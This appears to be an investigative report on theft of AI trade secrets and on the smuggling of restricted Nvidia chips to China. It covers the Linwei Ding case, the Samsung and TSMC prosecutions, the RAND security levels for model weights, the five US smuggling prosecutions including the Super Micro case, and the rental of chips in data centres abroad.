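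The acquittal depended on when Ding committed the thefts. Prosecutors had told the jury that he did so when he uploaded the files, up to April 2023. Their evidence about the Chinese state came mostly from later that year, when he sought business from state-owned companies and applied to a Shanghai government programme that recruits skilled people from abroad. To link the two, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, prosecutors argued that Ding had planned to work with the state since 2022 and that he continued the same crime in December 2023 by downloading the files to his own computer. Chhabria answered that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his ruling, in which he wrote that by late 2023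 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

Prosecutors did not have to prove that Ding was working for China, though The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributes the acquittal to their failure to do so. The verdict might have stood on the same evidence if they had based the charge on the December download.

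On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years, and the defence for three months of home confinement. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a systematic theft. Federal guidelines tie sentences for theft largely to financial loss, so the low range suggests that prosecutors had not established a large loss. Ding must also pay almost $190,000 in restitution for Google's costs, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding has appealed his conviction, and the Justice Department has appealed the acquittal.

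On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals court, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related companies, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which the government had first applied in February 2026 against a Russian broker of hacking tools. Under the act, officials must find that a foreign company knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of trade secrets. The theft must also threaten US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, according to the National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. Officials do not have to show that a foreign government benefited, and no jury reviews their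 findings.

MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The denial is hard to reconcile with the trial record, which shows that Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 giving MiraclePlus 7% of his company. However, the agreement does not prove that MiraclePlus paid any money. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

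### Phone processors and Iran

In February 2026 a grand jury in California indicted three Iranian citizens who worked as engineers in Silicon Valley: Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* lists the charges as conspiracy, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction of justice. They do not include economic espionage.

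The Google technology in this case is the Tensor processor in Pixel phones, not the similarly named TPU, and the files covered subjects such as processor security and cryptography. Prosecutors allege that Samaneh Ghandali sent more than 300 files to a messaging service outside the United States and that her sister, then an intern at Google, sent 34 more. JNS's *Grand jury indicts three Silicon Valley engineers in alleged trade secrets theft* adds that, on the eve of a trip to Iran in December 2023, Samaneh Ghandali allegedly photographed secret material on Khosravi's work computer screen. The pictures were then opened in Iran on devices linked to the couple.

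These allegations are untested. Prosecutors say Samaneh Ghandali denied sharing confidential data when Google confronted her. Jacobs reports in *Former Google engineers charged with stealing Tensor chip trade secrets* that the charging documents do not specify whether anyone else received the files. Opening a file while visiting Iran takes it into the country, but does not necessarily give it to the Iranian government.

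### Manufacturing secrets in Taiwan and South Korea

A chip's design is of limited use without a factory to make it, and the most valuable manufacturing secrets belong to companies in Taiwan and South Korea. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers over secrets from TSMC's 2-nanometre process, then its newest. One of them, Chen Li-ming, had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes chipmaking machines. Prosecutors alleged that he persuaded two former colleagues to give him access to confidential files, which he photographed. They said he wanted to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines so that TSMC would buy them for 2-nanometre production. The prosecutors asked for sentences of 14, nine and seven years.

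Tokyo Electron dismissed Chen and said its own inquiry had found no sign that the information had reached outsiders. In December 2025 prosecutors also charged the subsidiary with failing to prevent the theft. The alleged beneficiary was a supplier from a friendly country that wanted to sell TSMC more machines. Taiwan's National Security Act can still apply, because it covers anyone who takes secrets of designated key technologies intending to use them abroad. An American prosecutor with the same facts could charge theft but would struggle to prove economic espionage.

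The South Korean cases concern DRAM, the memory that manufacturers stack to make high-bandwidth memory for AI chips. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing DRAM technology to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker. In December prosecutors charged ten more people, including former Samsung employees who had moved to CXMT. The prosecutors alleged that one engineer had copied hundreds of steps of Samsung's manufacturing process by hand into a notebook, and that CXMT used the information to become the first Chinese company to mass-produce a more advanced generation of DRAM.

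If the allegations are true, the Samsung theft matters more to China's AI industry than Ding's files do, because a shortage of memory limits how many AI chips Chinese companies can make. Prosecutors estimated that Samsung lost 5 trillion won (roughly $3.5 billion) in sales in 2024 alone. That estimate depends on how far CXMT would have got without the notebook, which can't be observed.

### Lawsuits over departing staff

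AI companies in the United States also accuse each other of theft when employees change jobs. California does not enforce clauses that bar people from joining a competitor, so a trade-secret suit is one of the few ways to restrict what a former employee does next. These civil suits have a lower standard of proof than criminal trials, but most are settled or dismissed before a court tests the evidence.

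In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, for allegedly copying confidential files about its Grok models to his own devices. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had hired several xAI employees in order to obtain source code and information about how xAI runs its data centres. OpenAI denied this and called the suit part of a harassment campaign by Elon Musk. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to file a new version. She found that xAI had described misconduct by former employees but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged it or used what they took.

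Scale AI, which prepares training data, made a similar claim in September 2025 against a former employee and his new employer, Mercor, saying he had taken more than 100 documents about Scale's customers. Mercor replied that he had old files in a personal online folder but that it had never looked at them. Recruits often bring files with them, and it is much harder to prove that the new employer wanted or used the files than to find the copies.

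### Intruders

An outsider has to break in to reach files that an employee like Ding already has permission to open, and the confirmed break-ins at AI companies have yielded less than the insider cases. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

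Several later incidents began at suppliers. In November 2025 an attacker took the names and email addresses of some OpenAI API customers from Mixpanel, a company that analysed website traffic for OpenAI. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had used an outside contractor's systems to gain unauthorised access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Anthropic said it was investigating. Such access lets someone query a model, and perhaps use its answers to imitate it, but does not give them its weights.

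Nvidia confirmed in 2022 that hackers had stolen employee passwords and proprietary information, some of which they published. The Dutch newspaper *NRC* reported in 2023 that a hacking group linked to China had been inside the network of NXP, a large Dutch chip designer, from late 2017 until early 2020 and had looked for chip designs. NXP said the breach had caused no material damage.

### Have thieves taken a leading model's weights?

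No leading developer has publicly confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of one of its most advanced closed models, but weights have leaked after developers shared them with outsiders. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Publication made both leaks obvious, but a government that stole weights would have good reason to keep them to itself.

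The best-known study of AI model theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the American research institute RAND published in May 2024. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and sorts attackers into five classes by the resources they can devote to one operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
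| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top state agency, highest priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Each class has a matching security level that would probably allow a developer to stop attackers of that class. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that developers would need help from national security agencies to do so. It recommended, among other measures, keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and limiting how the weights can leave the network. RAND based its assessment on expert interviews and known attacks on other industries, so the levels are informed judgements rather than measured rates of success.

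In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protections, including limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights, which make a very large file slow to steal. The protections were meant to stop criminals and similar groups, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised the same year, recommends higher RAND security levels as models gain more dangerous abilities. Both documents describe what the companies intend, without enough detail for outsiders to check whether the defences work.

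### The thefts that nobody reports

Google almost failed to catch Ding. According to The Wire China's account of the trial, its security staff noticed in early December 2023 that he had uploaded 66 files, and an investigator questioned him by video. Ding was in China at the time, and an intern in California was swiping Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at the office. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case without finding the other uploads, which had begun a year and a half earlier.

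Google learned the rest only in late December, when someone outside the company told it about Ding's presentation in Beijing. Its monitoring software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, and Ding's copying had removed the authors' names and folder details that the software used to recognise internal documents. A thief who used the same method but did not present in public might have left for China with the files. Google's monitoring did catch the alleged transfers in the phone-processor case, but it can detect little when someone photographs a screen or takes notes by hand.

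Court cases cannot show how often insiders steal AI secrets or what a typical thief is like. People who boast to investors or upload thousands of pages are more likely to end up in court than those who take a few important documents and say nothing. The cases probably also understate the role of governments, whose intelligence services can train a recruit to avoid such mistakes. Other incidents are missing from court records because companies keep them to themselves, as OpenAI did in 2023. Some victims find out only by chance. NXP learned of the intruders in its network only after the same group had broken into a Dutch airline, whose investigators traced the group back to NXP.

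## Court records on smuggling: how restricted servers reached China

Between November 2025 and October 2026, federal prosecutors in five American cities announced charges that describe how sellers allegedly moved Nvidia chips to China without a licence. The five cases name 14 people, at least two of whom have pleaded guilty, and most of the claims about the others are still allegations.

The most serious charge is breaking the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison per violation. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted wilfully, knowing that the export was unlawful. Sales to locally owned companies in Malaysia or Thailand needed no licence at the time unless the seller knew the chips were bound for China. Prosecutors therefore concentrate on false documents, changed labels and private messages, because people who believe a sale is legal have little reason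 to hide it.

| Case | Goods | Value given by prosecutors | Alleged route | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa (Janford Realtor) | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and ten supercomputers with H100s stopped | $3.89 million in payments from China | Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Houston (Operation Gatekeeper) | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million, exported or attempted | Singapore and Malaysia, then Hong Kong and China | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty, October 2025; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
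| Atlanta | 1,250 servers ordered, none delivered | About $170 million for the first 750 | Thailand (planned) | Three people charged, March 2026 |
| New York (Super Micro) | Servers with restricted Nvidia chips | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | Sun pleaded guilty, autumn 2026; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is at large |
| Los Angeles (Earthmade) | Servers with A100s and H100s | More than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Lui charged, autumn 2026 |

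### The buyer and its paperwork

A smuggler first needs a buyer that looks legitimate, which in the Tampa case was Janford Realtor, a company owned by two of the defendants, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li. Despite its name, Janford never took part in a property deal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that, according to the indictment, the defendants looked for customers in China and then ordered chips through Janford and a second American company. Prosecutors say that Brian Raymond supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama. Raymond had also been a consultant to Corvex, which told Fortune that it had no part in the alleged scheme and had withdrawn a job offer to him.

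The Houston case began with Hao Global, a Texas company that its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, founded in 2014. It did no business until October 2024, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. It then operated from a vacant office suite and bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina. Both companies were American, so this first sale was not an export and needed no licence. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without one.

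Buyers abroad usually have to sign a statement about who will use the servers and where. In the Atlanta case, suppliers checked such a statement and the sale fell through. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* sets out the allegations against Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy English. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers in the name of a Thai company, 600 of them with a chip that needed a licence for export to China. He allegedly signed a certificate that the servers would not go to China and later paid more than $20 million towards the order.

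When the server company prepared to review the order, English asked it to include Zheng and Kelly in the emails. The company replied that Zheng's business was based in China and that it was odd that nobody from the Thai buyer was included. The chip manufacturer then could not verify the Thai customer, and the sale was never completed. In April 2024 English allegedly tried again, with 500 servers and a second Thai company, and failed again.

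Prosecutors rely on private messages to show that the three men knew where the chips were going. Kelly drafted an invitation to possible partners that mentioned customers in China and called China a banned country. Zheng replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." He also assured Kelly that nobody could use their conversations as evidence against them.

CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports Nvidia's claim that the failed orders show its checks work well. The checks worked here, but the defendants had drawn attention to themselves by adding a Chinese company to the emails. The case provides no evidence on whether the checks catch buyers who avoid that mistake.

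### Third countries and false labels

Earthmade Computer, Greg Lui's company near Los Angeles, allegedly sent servers to Malaysia and Singapore and had freight companies forward them to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order from the indictment, for 27 H100 servers priced at about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, one of Lui's associates emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had been shipped to China.

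If the email is genuine, it is strong evidence of where the servers went, though prosecutors must still prove that Lui knew this. At the same price per server, $300 million would buy more than 1,000 servers. The alleged buyers included the Chinese government, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

In the Houston case, Hsu's first sale was worth $10.8 million. He travelled to North Carolina on 12 November 2024 to inspect the chips, then supplied shipping papers that falsely described them as "Computer Servers". Covering Katy News reports that the chips left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong. In February 2025, Commerce Department agents stopped another 32 chips in Atlanta.

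Some chips were also relabelled. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, people working for Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, removed the Nvidia labels in American warehouses and replaced them with labels bearing the name SANDKYAN, a company that does not exist. The export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. An undercover agent watched the relabelling in a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day.

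The new labels could mislead customs officers, but the buyers still wanted to check what was in the boxes. Prosecutors allege that Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips for a logistics company in Hong Kong, and agreed that the inspectors would be told not to mention China. After the authorities detained some of the equipment, prosecutors say, he also discussed what story his company could tell to get it released.

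### The money

Investigators can also follow payments, which have to pass through banks. Hsu's company had almost no money, and he funded the purchases with more than $50 million in transfers from companies and individuals with ties to China. Nicholas Ganjei, the American prosecutor in charge, said some of the money came from a Hong Kong logistics company, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Gong and Yuan are accused of conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company as well.

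In the Los Angeles case, Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia, the transit country. The payments fit the story that the customers were Malaysian, but a shipping company normally carries servers for a customer and does not pay for them.

Neither pattern proves smuggling on its own. For example, a Chinese investor may lawfully finance a data centre in Malaysia. But a payment from someone other than the customer named on the paperwork gives investigators reason to ask who really bought the goods.

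### The Super Micro case

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and sat on its board; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a contractor they call a broker and "fixer". They say the scheme began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

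Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they told executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers in its own name. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The smugglers in the Tampa and Houston cases were customers, but two of the alleged organisers here worked for the seller and had to deceive their colleagues in compliance with false records.

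Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they give no figure for diverted servers outside those weeks. Some news reports treat the full $2.5 billion as smuggled. If prosecutors are right, the value of servers diverted over the two years is between these amounts. The diffusion rule, which would have required licences for exports to much of Southeast Asia, was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, which may explain the rush of shipments in the preceding weeks.

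Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the company in Southeast Asia was Thai and that the servers went to Alibaba. Alibaba denies receiving the banned hardware.

Super Micro's compliance staff audited Company-1 in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors say the defendants had sent the real servers to China and then filled a rented warehouse with non-working copies. According to the indictment, one of the auditors was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

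The Commerce Department also arranged to inspect Company-1's servers. On 18 December 2025, the day before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same dummies. They used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the dummies and their boxes, then repacked the dummies in Super Micro packaging. Sun allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

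An inspector who only counted the machines and compared their serial numbers with a list could have found nothing wrong. Switching on a random sample would have exposed the dummies, although this is slow in a warehouse without the power and cooling that AI servers need. Keeping the servers in a warehouse was itself a warning sign. New AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so a company that had bought them for its own use would normally want them running in a data centre.

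Sun pleaded guilty to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November 2026, but Tom's Hardware reported the plea when Liaw's trial was still due to start on 2 November, so Sun probably entered it in October. He must provide information and testify if prosecutors ask him to. He is confined to his home in New York until his sentencing, scheduled for 8 September 2027.

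Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. His next court date is 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan, and US prosecutors describe him as a fugitive. Super Micro denies knowing about the scheme and has cut ties with all three men. Shareholders have sued the company, claiming it concealed how much it depended on illegal sales to China.

### Prosecutions in Taiwan and Singapore

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors allege 74 of the servers entered China. If each held eight chips, those 74 servers contained 592 B300s, equal to roughly 1,500 to 2,250 H100s, depending on whether the comparison includes the B300's fastest, 4-bit mode. The number is small, but the B300 is far more powerful than any chip the United States has agreed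 to sell to China. The Taiwanese authorities have also searched six people's homes and examined Super Micro employees' computers. Super Micro says it cooperated and denies that anyone raided its offices.

Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over server sales reportedly worth about $390 million. Prosecutors accuse them of lying to suppliers about who would use the machines. K. Shanmugam, then Singapore's law minister, said Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers, which probably contained Nvidia chips, and the servers had gone on to Malaysia. Investigators then had to find out whether Malaysia was their final destination.

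Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls as such, but deceiving a supplier is a crime there wherever the goods end up. A fraud conviction would therefore prove that the men lied about the customer, but not necessarily that the servers reached China.

### Disputes over evidence

A change in American policy complicated the Houston prosecution. Officials announced the investigation, called Operation Gatekeeper, on the same day in December 2025 that President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Many of the smuggled chips were H200s, according to The Wire China. Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty and asked for a jury trial.

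In June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to give the defence unpublished White House papers about the new policy. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that the Justice Department said the papers were privileged, and that Hoyt had indicated he would dismiss the case if the department withheld them. Within weeks he withdrew the order and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

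The new policy does not make the earlier exports legal. Sellers still need a licence for H200s, and the defendants allegedly hid their shipments at a time when officials would almost certainly have refused to license them. But the policy could make it harder for prosecutors to persuade a jury that these chips threatened national security.

EconoTimes also reports that a judge excluded key evidence in one of the five cases it examined, but it doesn't name the case or explain the judge's reasons. This ruling is separate from Hoyt's order, which concerned papers the defence wanted to see. American judges exclude evidence for several reasons, such as investigators having obtained it through an unlawful search. Excluding evidence can ruin a prosecution even when the evidence is accurate, so an acquittal or a dropped charge would not show that the chips stayed out of China.

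In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese citizen to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). A single deal can bring in millions of dollars, so a sentence this short may do little to deter people who expect to avoid being caught.

### What the guilty pleas establish

Hsu pleaded guilty, admitting that he knowingly broke export law. The Houston case therefore shows that a company with almost no assets could buy restricted chips from an American supplier and send some of them abroad with false papers. The headline figure of $160 million includes attempted exports. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China and that they stopped roughly $100 million more.

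Hsu's plea contains little information about who used the chips. Ganjei said such chips could help design weapons and operate drones, but KEDT reports that prosecutors would not speculate about what the buyers were doing with them or whether a foreign government was involved.

Sun's guilty plea to conspiracy gives prosecutors a witness who took part in the scheme, but Liaw's jury would still have to weigh Sun's testimony and could discount it because he hopes for a lighter sentence. The plea does not necessarily confirm every amount in the indictment, including the $510 million.

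### Why the cases give only a minimum

Totals across cases can be misleading. In *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China*, Dennis (2026) adds $510 million from New York, $300 million from Los Angeles, $160 million from Houston and $3.89 million from Tampa to get about $974 million. The Houston figure includes chips that never left the United States, and the Tampa figure counts payments instead of goods. Counting only goods that prosecutors say reached China gives about $860 million plus Tampa's 400 A100s, and most of this is still alleged.

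The five cases also leave out other American prosecutions. In August 2025 prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who were linked to the Californian company ALX Solutions. The U.S. Department of Justice accuses them of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. According to a second statement by the department, investigators found messages on their seized phones about sending the chips through Malaysia to evade export law.

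Any total from court cases is also out of date. The alleged Atlanta conspiracy began in May 2023, but prosecutors did not charge anyone until March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Gong dates his alleged conspiracy to November 2023, two years before his arrest. With delays this long, much of the smuggling in 2025 and 2026 may not appear in court until 2028 or later.

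Prosecutors also have to find the smugglers. In these cases they had an undercover agent in a warehouse, incriminating messages and a camera recording of people changing labels. A group that kept fewer records might never reach court. American prosecutors also have difficulty arresting people who stay abroad, as Chang's absence shows. If the allegations are true, court records therefore give a minimum for the amount of smuggling, but not the total.

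### The agency that enforces the rules

BIS has few resources for this work. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 financial year, which had to pay for licensing, rule-writing and enforcement for all the goods it controls, including those bound for Russia and Iran. The servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of that year were worth more than twice that budget. For 2026 Congress raised the budget to about $235 million, less than the roughly $303 million the White House had requested.

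Officers from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can visit a foreign buyer to check that goods are where they should be. BIS made about 1,500 such checks worldwide in 2023, for all kinds of goods. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that one BIS export control officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia. One officer could not visit every data centre in the region often enough to notice that servers had gone missing.

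BIS's budget is only part of what the government spends on fighting chip smuggling, because other agencies help. The FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and the Defense Department's criminal investigators all worked on some of the five cases. But these agencies usually become involved only after someone suspects a crime, and BIS still has to write the rules, decide on licences and check buyers who have done nothing obviously suspicious.

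Suppliers can do some of the checking more cheaply, since they know who ordered each server and often stay in contact with the buyer for repairs. In the Atlanta case, two suppliers questioned the buyers and allegedly prevented the diversion of more than a thousand servers. But a supplier loses revenue whenever it refuses an order, and its senior staff can work against its compliance department, as the New York indictment alleges.

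The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chip exports to Thailand and four other countries, so BIS can examine many buyers before the chips leave. Under that rule, Super Micro would have needed a licence to supply Company-1 if the buyer was Thai, as Tom's Hardware reports. But the rule also adds to the applications BIS must process, and Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands were already stuck at the agency.

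Smugglers may respond by sending chips through countries the new requirement does not cover, or by making more use of American front companies. The licence requirement for the five countries would not have stopped Hao Global's purchases, because both the company and its supplier were in the United States.

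## Investigations and testimony: rented chips, Megaspeed and Nvidia

Journalists found restricted Nvidia chips on sale in China well before American prosecutors announced the smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026. Journalists also uncovered most of what is publicly known about Chinese companies renting such chips abroad. Their reporting on Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, helped bring Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, before Congress in December 2026.

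### The resale market in China

In June 2023 Reuters visited Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics district, where vendors offered A100s for about $20,000 each, twice the usual price. The *New York Times* reported in August 2024 that representatives of 11 companies there said they sold or transported banned chips. One businessman described sending more than 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips from Hong Kong to the mainland in a deal worth $103 million, and showed reporters messages about the delivery. Chinese law did not forbid the trade, so dealers could advertise smuggled chips openly.

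Nvidia cannot legally repair banned chips in China, and in July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies had taken over the work. One in Shenzhen said it repaired up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Most of the chips were A100s and H100s. The A100s could have arrived legally before October 2022, but deliveries of the H100 had hardly begun when the licence requirement took effect, so a steady supply of broken H100s is good evidence of smuggling.

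The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months. Its reporters examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings and spoke to people involved in the deals. Chinese dealers were offering the B200, which Nvidia had never been allowed to sell in China, for about 50% more than it cost in the United States.

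Contracts are better evidence than a dealer's word, but a dealer can sign one before having any chips to deliver. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors later alleged that $510 million worth of servers went to China during a few weeks of the same period. That allegation makes the $1 billion figure plausible, although both figures may include some of the same machines.

Many of the people quoted in these reports are unnamed. Their accounts can establish that a market exists, particularly when different news organisations find it independently and see documents. The accounts are weaker evidence of the market's size, because each trader sees only a few deals and may exaggerate them to attract customers.

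Nvidia told the *Financial Times* that building data centres from smuggled products was a losing proposition, because it supports only authorised products. Judging by the repair shops, buyers seem able to manage without that support, though at extra cost.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies also use restricted chips without bringing them into China, by renting them from data-centre operators in countries such as Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan. This was largely legal until November 2026, although BIS claims that some arrangements already needed a licence.

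The *Wall Street Journal* described one example in June 2025. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to take the finished model's weights back to China.

In November 2025 the same newspaper traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta. Indosat, an Indonesian telephone company, had bought them for roughly $100 million, and its customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. A month later the *Financial Times* reported that Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, had access to many of the 15,000 Blackwell chips that the Japanese company Datasection ran in Osaka. Tencent had reportedly arranged this through another company, under a three-year contract worth more than $1.2 billion.

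| Place | Operator | Reported customer | Reported size | Total TPP compared with the 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka, Japan | Datasection | Tencent | Many of 15,000 Blackwell chips | Up to about 45 times |
| Jakarta, Indonesia | Indosat | INF Tech | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | Nearly 8 times |
| Malaysia | Not named | Not named | About 300 servers | About 3 times, if each held eight H100s |

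The last column uses the November 2026 rule's limit of 12 million TPP for Chinese customers. All three arrangements would exceed it.

Outsiders can check such arrangements more easily than smuggling, because the operators are established companies that announce contracts and build large, visible sites. The customer's name is often harder to confirm, because an operator may leave it out of its announcements and reporters then have to rely on unnamed sources.

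Politicians often rely on the same reporting. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips abroad. Her letter cited press accounts, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the committee, also referred to "reports" when he raised remote access at the December hearing. Neither senator's statement independently confirms the original stories.

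Companies were planning more of these sites when BIS changed the rules. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* summarises a *New York Times* report on A201, a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers. It is expected to supply computing power to a large Chinese technology company. The operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. The *New York Times* alleged that Lutnick had tried to weaken the restrictions on AI chip sales, but the business connection does not prove that he did so to benefit the operator.

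### Megaspeed and its inspectors

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that began as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming business, as Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. It was founded in 2023 and quickly became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. In October 2025 the *New York Times* put its purchases at nearly $2 billion, and two months later Bloomberg put them at at least $4.6 billion.

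American investigators have examined whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China and who owns the company. Ownership matters because a company with a Chinese parent needed a licence under the 2023 rule, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the US government had announced no charges against it by early December 2026.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

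Nvidia had been making its own checks. Jensen Huang told senators that new servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre sets them up. He said Nvidia came to believe that Megaspeed's staff "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025.

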